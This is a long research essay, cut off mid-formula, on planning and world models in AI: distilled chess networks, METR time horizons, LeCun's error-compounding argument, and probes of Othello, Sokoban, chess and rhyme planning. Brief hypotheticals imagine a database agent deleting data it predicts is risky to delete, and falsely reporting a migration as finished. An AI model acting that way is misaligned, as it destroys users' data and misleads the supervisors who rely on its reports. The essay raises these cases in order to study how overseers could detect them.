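Planning takes time at every move, but a network can learn to imitate its results. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches ahead, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one copy of the program about 24 years.

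The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to reproduce the estimates. It takes a position s and a candidate move a, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. For one example, the loss is

−Σ_z q(z) · log P(z | s, a)

where z runs over the ranges, P is the network's output and q puts most of its weight on the range that contains Stockfish's estimate. To play, a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning. The network doesn't have to predict the next position, and nothing searches a tree.

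The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In a tournament among programs, the network finished about 410 points behind the version of Stockfish used to train it. With that gap, Stockfish would take about 91% of the points in games between the two.

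The tournament also measured what search adds to a network that already plays well:

| Program | Value network, no tree search | With 400 search simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 478 rating points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. The searchless network also had trouble finishing won games. In a won position, several moves fall into the top range of winning chances, and the network had no way to stick to one plan, so it could drift between winning plans until it drew or even lost. The researchers fixed this by using Stockfish to choose the move whenever the top five moves all looked winning.

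So a policy can replace much of planning, but in chess it can't replace all of it. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), the strongest chess program that year was Stockfish 17, which still uses search. Chess suits search unusually well because its rules are known and exact, so a long rollout accumulates no errors about the resulting positions, and because simulating a move takes almost no computation. Go and shogi have the same properties.

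These results are weaker evidence about office work, because the network learned from an existing planner, Stockfish. No comparable planner exists for tasks like reorganizing a company's files, so developers of language-model agents need another source of training signal.

### Replayed experience does part of a model's job

The main argument for learned models in 2018 was that they need less data. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) challenged this argument in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* Many model-free agents store past transitions and train on them repeatedly, a method called *experience replay*. If an agent queries a learned model only about situations in the store, a model that reproduces every stored transition perfectly returns exactly what the store already contains, and an imperfect model returns something worse.

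They also proved that a learned model can make training unstable. For a simple kind of value estimate, learning from a store of complete episodes always converges if the program samples the store evenly. But when a learned model generates the next states, the estimates can grow without limit. This can happen because the model may generate states that are rare in the store. The program never corrects the values of those states directly, but they still change when it updates similar states.

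One experiment compared two agents on 26 Atari games. SimPLe trained its policy only on sequences generated by a learned video model, and had about 100,000 real interactions per game, or two hours of play. Rainbow DQN, with slightly adjusted settings, replayed stored transitions from its own play. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It scored higher on 17 of the games, and trained on 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million generated ones.

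However, a replay store has no record of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Soft Actor-Critic also uses replay, but the model-based MBPO matched its performance on a simulated four-legged robot with a tenth of the real steps, because MBPO's model could predict the results of actions that the improved policy would now take. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected models to help when an agent plans forward from its current situation to choose an action, or works backward to find which earlier actions deserve credit. Their result counts against using a model to generate extra practice data, but it has little bearing on a planner like the one in V-JEPA 2-AC, which uses its model to choose each action.

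### When trying is cheaper than predicting

A programmer can run tests to see whether a change works, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. In both cases, getting the real answer takes little effort and a wrong attempt does little harm, so a learned simulator would save little and add errors of its own. Brooks's view that the world is its own best model fits software much better than it fitted robots.

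Checks that are easy to run also provide the training signal that office work lacks. In reinforcement learning on a language model, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This stage is model-free because it doesn't fit a transition function. Pretraining was a prediction task, so the weights may already hold much knowledge about what follows from what. But the score depends only on the outcome, so the training doesn't require the policy to use that knowledge.

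The pattern of recent progress fits this account. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, which tested models without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. However, Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to detect a change reliably. The timing alone also does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup on the other measures.

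Ease of checking explains this lead only where an agent can safely try an action and see the result. Nobody can safely test the deletion of an original database by deleting it. An engineer can build a *sandbox*, a disposable copy of the system where mistakes don't matter, but a sandbox is also a simulator, even if nobody had to train it, and it helps only if the agent uses it. For an email to a customer or a payment to a supplier, there may be no adequate copy. In that case, the agent can examine the consequences beforehand only by predicting them.

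### How far language-model agents have come

METR's *time horizon* is the most widely used measure of these agents' progress. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks and estimates how the agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in minutes.

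The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

The same update included tasks that require judgment, on which the agents did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than human graders did.

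Figures from inside a company are also more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed without help on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly overstate what agents can do in practice.

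He is right that the gap is large. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of at most a few hours on that work, far below 27 hours. But the two sets of tasks differ, and METR's headline figure applies to work with a checkable answer. By OpenAI's figures, the success rate in both length ranges at least doubled in seven months, so performance on the messier work is improving too, from a lower starting point.

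None of this evidence compares designs directly. METR's chart covers public language models and leaves out agents that plan with a separate learned model. Spending also differs. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes investors committing trillions of dollars to the leading developers of language models. That spending presumably explains some of language models' lead. Still, the money went to an approach that was already producing results, and broad knowledge and easy checks would help at any budget.

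### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun accepts that language models are useful. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are becoming really good at writing code, but he denies that this leads to human-level intelligence. His position predicts much of the evidence above, which makes it stronger than critics of his bolder remarks sometimes allow. Text is made of discrete symbols, so a network can assign a probability to every possible next token, whereas sensor data is continuous, noisy and full of details that nobody could predict. On this view, success in code and mathematics was to be expected and is little evidence of how well the same methods would work in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

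LeCun argues partly from the amount of data. He estimates that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes: four years of 16 waking hours a day at 20 million bytes per second gives 1.7 × 10¹⁵. At around four bytes per token, a corpus of 10¹³ tokens comes to about 4 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has seen roughly 40 times more. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites another estimate of the optic nerve's capacity that is ten times lower, which would cut the ratio to about four, and notes that the true information content is probably lower by orders of magnitude, since one moment of vision looks much like the next. The byte count is therefore weak evidence. A better argument is that people rarely write down things that every child knows, such as how a wet glass slips, and that no quantity of text will fully make up for this.

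He also argues that an agent must be able to predict what its own actions will do, and he defines a world model as this ability. Alaswad and colleagues make the related point that a network trained on recorded text learns P(Y | X), how often Y accompanies X, while an agent needs P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if it causes X itself. The two can differ widely. For example, if administrators mostly delete databases that they have already checked, deletions in the training text would look safer than a deletion by an agent that has checked nothing.

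This is a serious objection to relying on pretraining alone. It is weaker against an agent that has since learned by acting and seeing the results, because its training data then includes the effects of its own choices. Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge that a separate world model can also mistake correlation for cause if it is trained only on passive recordings.

### Do errors doom long answers?

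LeCun's best-known argument is a short calculation. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the answer can never get back. The probability that all n tokens are correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000, and it halves every 69 tokens. Better training can reduce e, but a 50% chance of success over 1,000 tokens would require an e of about 0.0007, and the same chance on a job that takes an agent a million tokens would require an e a thousand times smaller. LeCun concludes that models that generate one token at a time cannot be the basis for reliable work on long tasks.

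Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent of each other, and that they are permanent. Without the first two, the general formula is

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

where e₁ is the chance of an error at the first token and each later term is the chance of an error at that token if everything before it was correct. LeCun's version requires every term to equal e.

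Errors that cluster give a very different result. If a model makes no errors on half of its problems and errs on 2% of tokens in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it answers at least half of the problems correctly, however long the answers are. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

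Permanence matters even more for agents. Miranda suggests a model with two conditions, on track and off track. Let e be the chance of going off track at each step and r the chance of getting back. An agent that starts on track is still (or again) on track after n steps with probability

r / (e + r) + [e / (e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If r = 0, this reduces to LeCun's formula. If e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the probability after 1,000 steps is 0.1 / 0.11, or about 91%, and it is almost the same after 10,000. The error rate is the same as before, but the agent now repairs its mistake at the next step one time in ten.

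Language-model agents can recover from mistakes. They run code, read the error message and try again, and when a proof checker rejects a bad step, they can replace it. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between systems with and without a checker, and proposes testing which formula fits their success rates better. A similar problem arises in imitation learning, where a program that has seen only correct behavior never learns to recover from mistakes. Reinforcement learning addresses this because the model trains on attempts that include its own mistakes. The rise in METR's horizons from about an hour to as much as 27 hours is hard to reconcile with errors that are both frequent and permanent.

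The argument also applies to world models, whose errors can build up over a rollout. Any agent that observes results and corrects itself can limit how much its errors build up, with or without a separate world model.

LeCun's formula still holds for actions that nobody can undo. The database agent, for example, loses data in 0.1% of deletions even after checking the copy, and noticing a loss afterward does not restore the data. Over 1,000 such deletions, the chance that it never loses anything is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

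### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025, after 12 years there, to pursue his alternative (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), is based in Paris. According to Fortune (2025), he aims to build systems that understand how the physical world works, keep a lasting memory, reason, and plan long series of actions, and Nabla, a health-technology company, will get first access to AMI's world models.

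In March 2026, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment (Hawley, 2026, *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion*). This was one of the largest first funding rounds for any start-up. The lead investors included Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions.

AMI has published little that outsiders could test. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that LeCun planned to release the first models "quickly" and that the company would publish papers and open-source some of its technology. French Tech Journal associates the company with LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns directly from pixels. But in September Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, described the company as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of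 secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. LeCun's case therefore still rests mainly on argument and on research systems such as Meta's V-JEPA 2. Ten months is a short time for this kind of research, so the lack of publications is not evidence that the approach fails.

### Robotics is still undecided

Robots are the fairest test of LeCun's view because they lack the advantages that helped language models in software. Trials are slow, mistakes break things, and there is no internet-scale collection of recorded robot actions to learn from. Developers are trying three designs.

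A *vision-language-action policy* applies the training approach of language models to robots. A network pretrained on images and text learns from robot recordings to turn a camera image and an instruction directly into movements. One such policy, π0.5, beat the planner RoboJEPA at picking up objects and placing them elsewhere, but did far worse at grasping and lifting.

Others keep the world model separate. Odyssey, a Californian company, connects its Odyssey-3 model to a specialized controller for each use, and the controller turns the model's predictions into commands. According to Inc. Russia, the company says robot arms learned from a few dozen hours of demonstrations and recovered from failed grasps, which the demonstrations had not included. It also says a controller trained on about two hours of one video game worked in another game without further training. So far, the public preview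 only generates interactive scenes, and robotics applications need further work.

In November 2026 a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, an open-source model that takes a scene and a written description of an action and generates a video of what may follow. Its purpose, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), is to let people and agents see an outcome before they act. If the videos are accurate, the model would be readable as well as separable.

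A separate world model can also be useful without running on the robot. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, and robot developers can use it to turn recordings of real places into simulations. A robot developed with these simulations may run an ordinary direct policy, much as Dreamer 4 does after training inside its world model.

The remaining design merges prediction and control in one network, which developers call a *world action model*. Runway, a company known for generating video, announced one called Praxis-1 in September 2026 and released its weights. In *Runway*, an essay he co-wrote, co-chief executive Germanidis explains that robot data is scarce and video is practically unlimited, so the company pretrains the network on video and then uses it as a policy that each customer adapts to its own robot. Standard Bots,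 which makes robot arms, is working with Runway to deploy Praxis-1.

Developers are taking more interest in prediction, but they are not converging on a separate planner. Much of the new work uses video to give a policy, which then acts directly, the broad background knowledge that text gave to language models. The evidence is thin. Most of it comes from companies describing their own demonstrations, and even the comparison between RoboJEPA and π0.5 gave the two systems their goals in different forms. If merged networks become standard, robots will have learned to predict the physical world, as LeCun wanted, but like Fast-WAM they may not use those predictions when they act.

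## What has been found inside networks trained without a separate world model

A network that acts without a separate world model may still have something like one in its weights. Training scores only the network's outputs, but a network that works out where the pieces are on a game board, or what a move would lead to, should often produce better outputs than one that does not. The outputs alone seldom show whether a network is doing this. The database agent, for example, generates "verify first" whether it is predicting data loss or repeating a habit. Researchers have therefore begun to examine the numbers inside networks, mostly small ones that play games.

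The results support three different claims: that a network has a record of the present state, that it can predict what follows from an action, and that it uses such predictions to choose what to do. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a database agent could register that a copy is unverified without predicting what would happen if the original were deleted. It could also predict that deleting the original is risky and delete it anyway.

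### Probes and interventions

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes it on to the next layer. A *probe* is a small separate classifier that researchers train to guess some fact about the world from those numbers. The simplest kind is linear:

p = softmax(W x)

Here x is the list of activations, W is a table of weights that the researchers fit, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For one square of a game board, p might have three entries, one each for black, white and empty.

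An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract. However, the probe may have computed the information itself, since a powerful enough classifier could reconstruct a board from a plain list of moves. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with an identical one trained on a network with random weights. Information can also be present in the activations without affecting anything the network does.

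To test whether information in a network's activations affects its output, researchers change the activations partway through the computation to represent a different state. They then let the remaining layers run and check whether the output changes as it should for that state. In *activation patching*, the replacement activations come from a run on a slightly different input. If the output shifts as predicted, the information at that point affects behavior, at least in the cases tested. The network may still have other routes to the same output. If an intervention has no effect, the network may only be getting the information from somewhere else.

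### Othello-GPT and the board it never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color, so which moves are legal depends on the position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, such as E3, and the network learned to predict the next square without being given the board or the rules.

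The move that Othello-GPT rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test for memorization, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

A probe with one hidden layer could read the board from the activations, misclassifying 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when the network had random weights. Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They compared the network's top-rated moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting one error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations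 alone. Another 1,000 altered boards could not arise in any legal game, so the network can't have memorized the right answers for them. The average for those was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

Linear probes did much worse, with errors on at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why. Othello-GPT does not record whether a disc is black or white. It records whether the disc belongs to the player who is about to move, which changes at every turn while the color stays the same. A linear probe trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.6% accurate. The edit also became much simpler:

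x′ = x + αd

where d is the direction in the activations that stands for, say, "mine", and α sets the strength of the push. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a version with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven types of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, with a different method, and its results also favored the hypothesis that such models can learn the board from move lists.

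This is very good evidence that the network has a state representation and uses it. It is less clear whether Othello-GPT has a world model in this report's sense. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier studies agree the network works in two steps, first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. Updating a board requires some knowledge of what a move does, and Nanda and colleagues found that the activations also mark which discs the latest move has flipped. But these experiments concern moves already made. A planner needs the board that would result from a move not yet made, and the edits did not test for that.

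### A Sokoban agent that forms plans

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game through 250 million steps of model-free training. Its network has a memory and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. Agents of this type have no explicit model to search, but they outperform MuZero at Sokoban and improve when they get extra time before moving.

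Bush and colleagues set three conditions for calling this planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes on the 32 activations that correspond to each square of the grid. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, if it ever would. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

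Across the whole grid, these guesses formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, an early route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the routes predicted its later actions with steadily increasing accuracy.

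For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built levels that have a short solution and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares along the short route, and a direction that pointed into the long route to the square where it began. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a comparison, they added random directions of similar size:

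| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with the random directions varied widely, but the probe directions did better in every case. This is hard to explain unless the agent has internal plans that guide its behavior. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from individual levels in which a plan visibly changed.

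The probes also recover less than a transition function would. They predict what this agent will do, whereas a transition function would also give the result of a push that the agent will never make. The network presumably uses some knowledge of how boxes move when it extends a route, but Bush and colleagues did not isolate that knowledge in a form that anyone could query. They also leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way. Sokoban is well suited to this kind of planning because its rules are fixed and the effects of each push are local.

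### Look-ahead in a chess network, and how other layers override it

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally searches a tree of moves, using a policy network to suggest candidates. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network without the search. It uses about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Each puzzle has one winning move, a best reply by the opponent and a follow-up move by the player. The paper tests whether the network has already computed the follow-up when it chooses the winning move.

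For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly in a way that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could copy the activations for one square at a time from the altered board into a run on the original. Doing this in one of the middle layers for the square where the follow-up move would land lowered the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the square where the winning move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

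Two further interventions traced how the information travels. Networks use a mechanism called attention to combine activations from different squares, with a numerical weight for each pair. One such weight carried information from the follow-up's square to the square of the winning move. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing all 4,095 other weights in the same unit. Other units link squares according to how a particular piece, such as a knight, moves. When the researchers stopped these units from using the follow-up's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. This suggests that the network had been computing what the piece would do after it arrived. A probe also identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

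This evidence comes closer than the Othello result to showing that a network predicts consequences and uses them to choose a move. But Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead and followed only one line of play in each, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a planner does.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have played if its computation had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move, but the network's final output was a different one. Jenner's tests gave similar, somewhat weaker results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. The later layers had shifted towards safe play, and 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations to reduce the weight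 given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

The search that supplies Leela's training targets would have put 93% of its weight on the winning move, so a misguided training target does not explain the failures. Sandmann and colleagues think a preference for safety, sensible in most games, carried over to positions where it was wrong. The result resembles a bypass inside a single network. A supervisor who had found the look-ahead mechanism and confirmed that it was working would still have predicted the wrong move.

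### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming couplets provide a similar test for language models. A model could write the second line freely and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. They separated its activations into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had started the next line, which ended in "a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned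 words in only about half of the poems they studied, though their method may have missed some.

Hanna and Ameisen argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that many other reports of planning in language models rest on too little evidence. A probe could predict the future output of a network that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but that would not show that the network plans. Hanna and Ameisen say a network plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

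One test of whether a language model plans ahead uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always chose "a", while the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely, so the largest model plans one word ahead.

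In couplets, by contrast, the models carried the rhyme forward but did not write the line to fit it. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The effect was considerable, since the 14-billion-parameter model produced a correct rhyme only about 60% of the time without interference. To check for backward planning, they removed the second line's last word and had the model fill it in again, still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about as often after the original line as after the line written under the intervention. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses a similar regeneration test to separate the two kinds of planning.

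In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) extended the rhyme test to three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer (95% interval 48% to 78%). Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, and kept relying on the last word of the first line as they wrote. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that all three models planned at the line break.

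These differences are a reason not to generalize from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Llama-3.1-70B shows that size alone does not produce the mechanism. A rhyme is also part of the model's own text, so choosing one in advance takes some foresight but does not require predicting how anything outside the model will respond. A database agent would need to make that kind of prediction.

### Taxi routes without a coherent map

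A network can make good next-step predictions even if its model of the environment is badly wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. Any column with space left is a legal move. If the columns hold 1,000 discs each, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It would score almost perfectly on a test of whether its next moves are legal, although it has no information about the board.

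Their remedy comes from a theorem about systems with a finite number of states. If two states really differ, some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other, but the shortest such sequence may be long. A test that looks only one move ahead can therefore miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that look further:

- **Compression.** Take two histories that lead to the same state. The network should allow the same continuations after both.
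- **Distinction.** Take two histories that lead to different states. The network should allow the right continuations after one and rule them out after the other.

For distinction, let B be the set of shortest sequences that are possible from the first state but not from the second. One of the scores is

recall = (sequences in B that the network allows after the first history but not after the second) / (all sequences in B)

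The random program scores zero, because it allows every move after every history.

They applied the tests to networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each ride became a list of directions, such as east or north. Some networks trained on shortest routes, some on routes varied to imitate traffic, and some on random routes. The networks predicted a valid turn nearly 100% of the time. They could usually find the shortest route between two intersections, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

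The compression and distinction tests showed that the networks were nevertheless far from having recovered the map. When the researchers reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied, it had streets running in physically impossible directions and passing over other streets. The networks' route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours. A detour brings the taxi to an intersection by an unusual series of turns. This would not matter to a network with an accurate map, which would need only the taxi's location and destination, but it may cause errors in one that depends on familiar series of turns. Vafa and colleagues also found incoherent models in networks trained on Othello and on logic puzzles, so a network can predict legal moves well without having an accurate model of the whole game.

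### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network's knowledge carries over to new questions. They simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. It made accurate predictions, even for solar systems it had not seen. Kepler could do as much in the seventeenth century with geometric rules about ellipses. Newton's later theory explained the orbits by a force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

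F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. To see whether the network had found anything similar, the researchers trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the true force on the planet at each point. A network that already organized orbits by Newton's quantities should have needed few examples. This one predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found that the network's forces followed a law that made no physical sense, and that the law changed depending on which solar systems the researchers had sampled.

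They developed this idea into a general method, the *inductive bias probe*. Suppose the world has a finite number of states. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network briefly on a few labeled inputs, and see what labels it gives to others. They repeat this with many random labelings and compute two scores:

R = P(same label | same state)

D = 1 − P(same label | different states)

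A network that sorts inputs by state should score high on both R and D, while one that gives every input the same label would score 1 on R but 0 on D. In Othello, the networks tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal next moves, even when the positions differed. Their original training had only required them to get the legal moves right.

According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the orbit failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and the cause was still unclear.

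The network in the orbit study may still have had a predictive model, because a program that reliably computes a planet's next position has captured how the system changes, whether or not it represents force. The experiment included no actions, so it provides little evidence about predicting the effects of a choice. But the network failed to reuse its knowledge for a different question about the same system. Such reuse is one of the main reasons to want a world model, and Vafa and colleagues found that networks with higher scores on their probe also did better when retrained for new tasks that depended on the state.

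### One model or many local rules

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit network learned piecemeal heuristics. On this reading, the network has many local rules, each reliable for some range of familiar inputs, but no single model that covers all of those inputs. The rules can agree with a true model almost everywhere in the training data and still contradict one another elsewhere.

Some of the studies that found internal models or plans also found local rules. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of an Othello game, their network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a simpler rule may suffice late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet editing the board representation still changed the late-game predictions correctly, with only 0.112 errors per position. The network apparently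 has both a board representation and simpler rules that bypass it. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe piecemeal planning abilities. In their account, a model may learn to plan for the word "accountant" but not for a rhyme because choosing between "a" and "an" affects its training score more.

The evidence therefore fits real but partial internal models that compete with shortcuts to determine a network's output, rather than a perfect model or none. In familiar situations, the model and the shortcuts produce the same output, so ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish between them.

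A better test would change one fact about the state and check several consequences. Suppose researchers had a probe that could read from the database agent's activations whether the copy was complete. They could then edit the activations to represent the copy as incomplete. If the agent's behavior depends on one shared model, it should postpone the deletion, predict a lower row count for the new database and stop reporting the migration as finished. If it depends on local rules, the agent might postpone the deletion but still report the migration as finished. In the Othello experiments, researchers checked only how their edits changed which moves the network treated as legal, so the results don't show which of these explanations is right.

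The same researchers could also bring the agent to that state by an unusual route, as the detours did for the taxis. For example, a colleague might mention in an email having made the copy by hand. An agent that passed both tests in many such cases would be hard to describe as a collection of local rules. A related approach infers the network's model from its choices, without examining its internals.

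None of these experiments tested an agent comparable to the leading ones of 2026. Among the networks whose size is public, the largest had 70 billion parameters, and the taxi and orbit networks were trained only on routes and orbits. Language models are trained on maps, traffic reports and physics textbooks, so they might do better on both tasks, or they might just have learned more rules.

Reinforcement learning may matter more for planning than size does. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in pretraining, the network always receives the correct preceding text. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the next prediction is no harder. A model that learns from its own attempts has to continue from whatever it wrote, so planning helps it more. The Sokoban agent learned this way and has the clearest internal plans of any network described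 here. But it also had a simpler world and a network designed to compute repeatedly before each move. The rhyme experiments did not separate the effects of reinforcement learning and size.

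## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A supervisor can sometimes learn what an agent knows without looking inside it, by seeing how its choices change with the stakes. Take the database agent again. Verifying a copy costs 1 unit and leaves a 0.001 risk of losing the data. An unverified deletion has some other risk, P, which the supervisor does not know. If the data is worth V units, an agent that minimizes expected cost will verify whenever

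P × V > 1 + 0.001 × V

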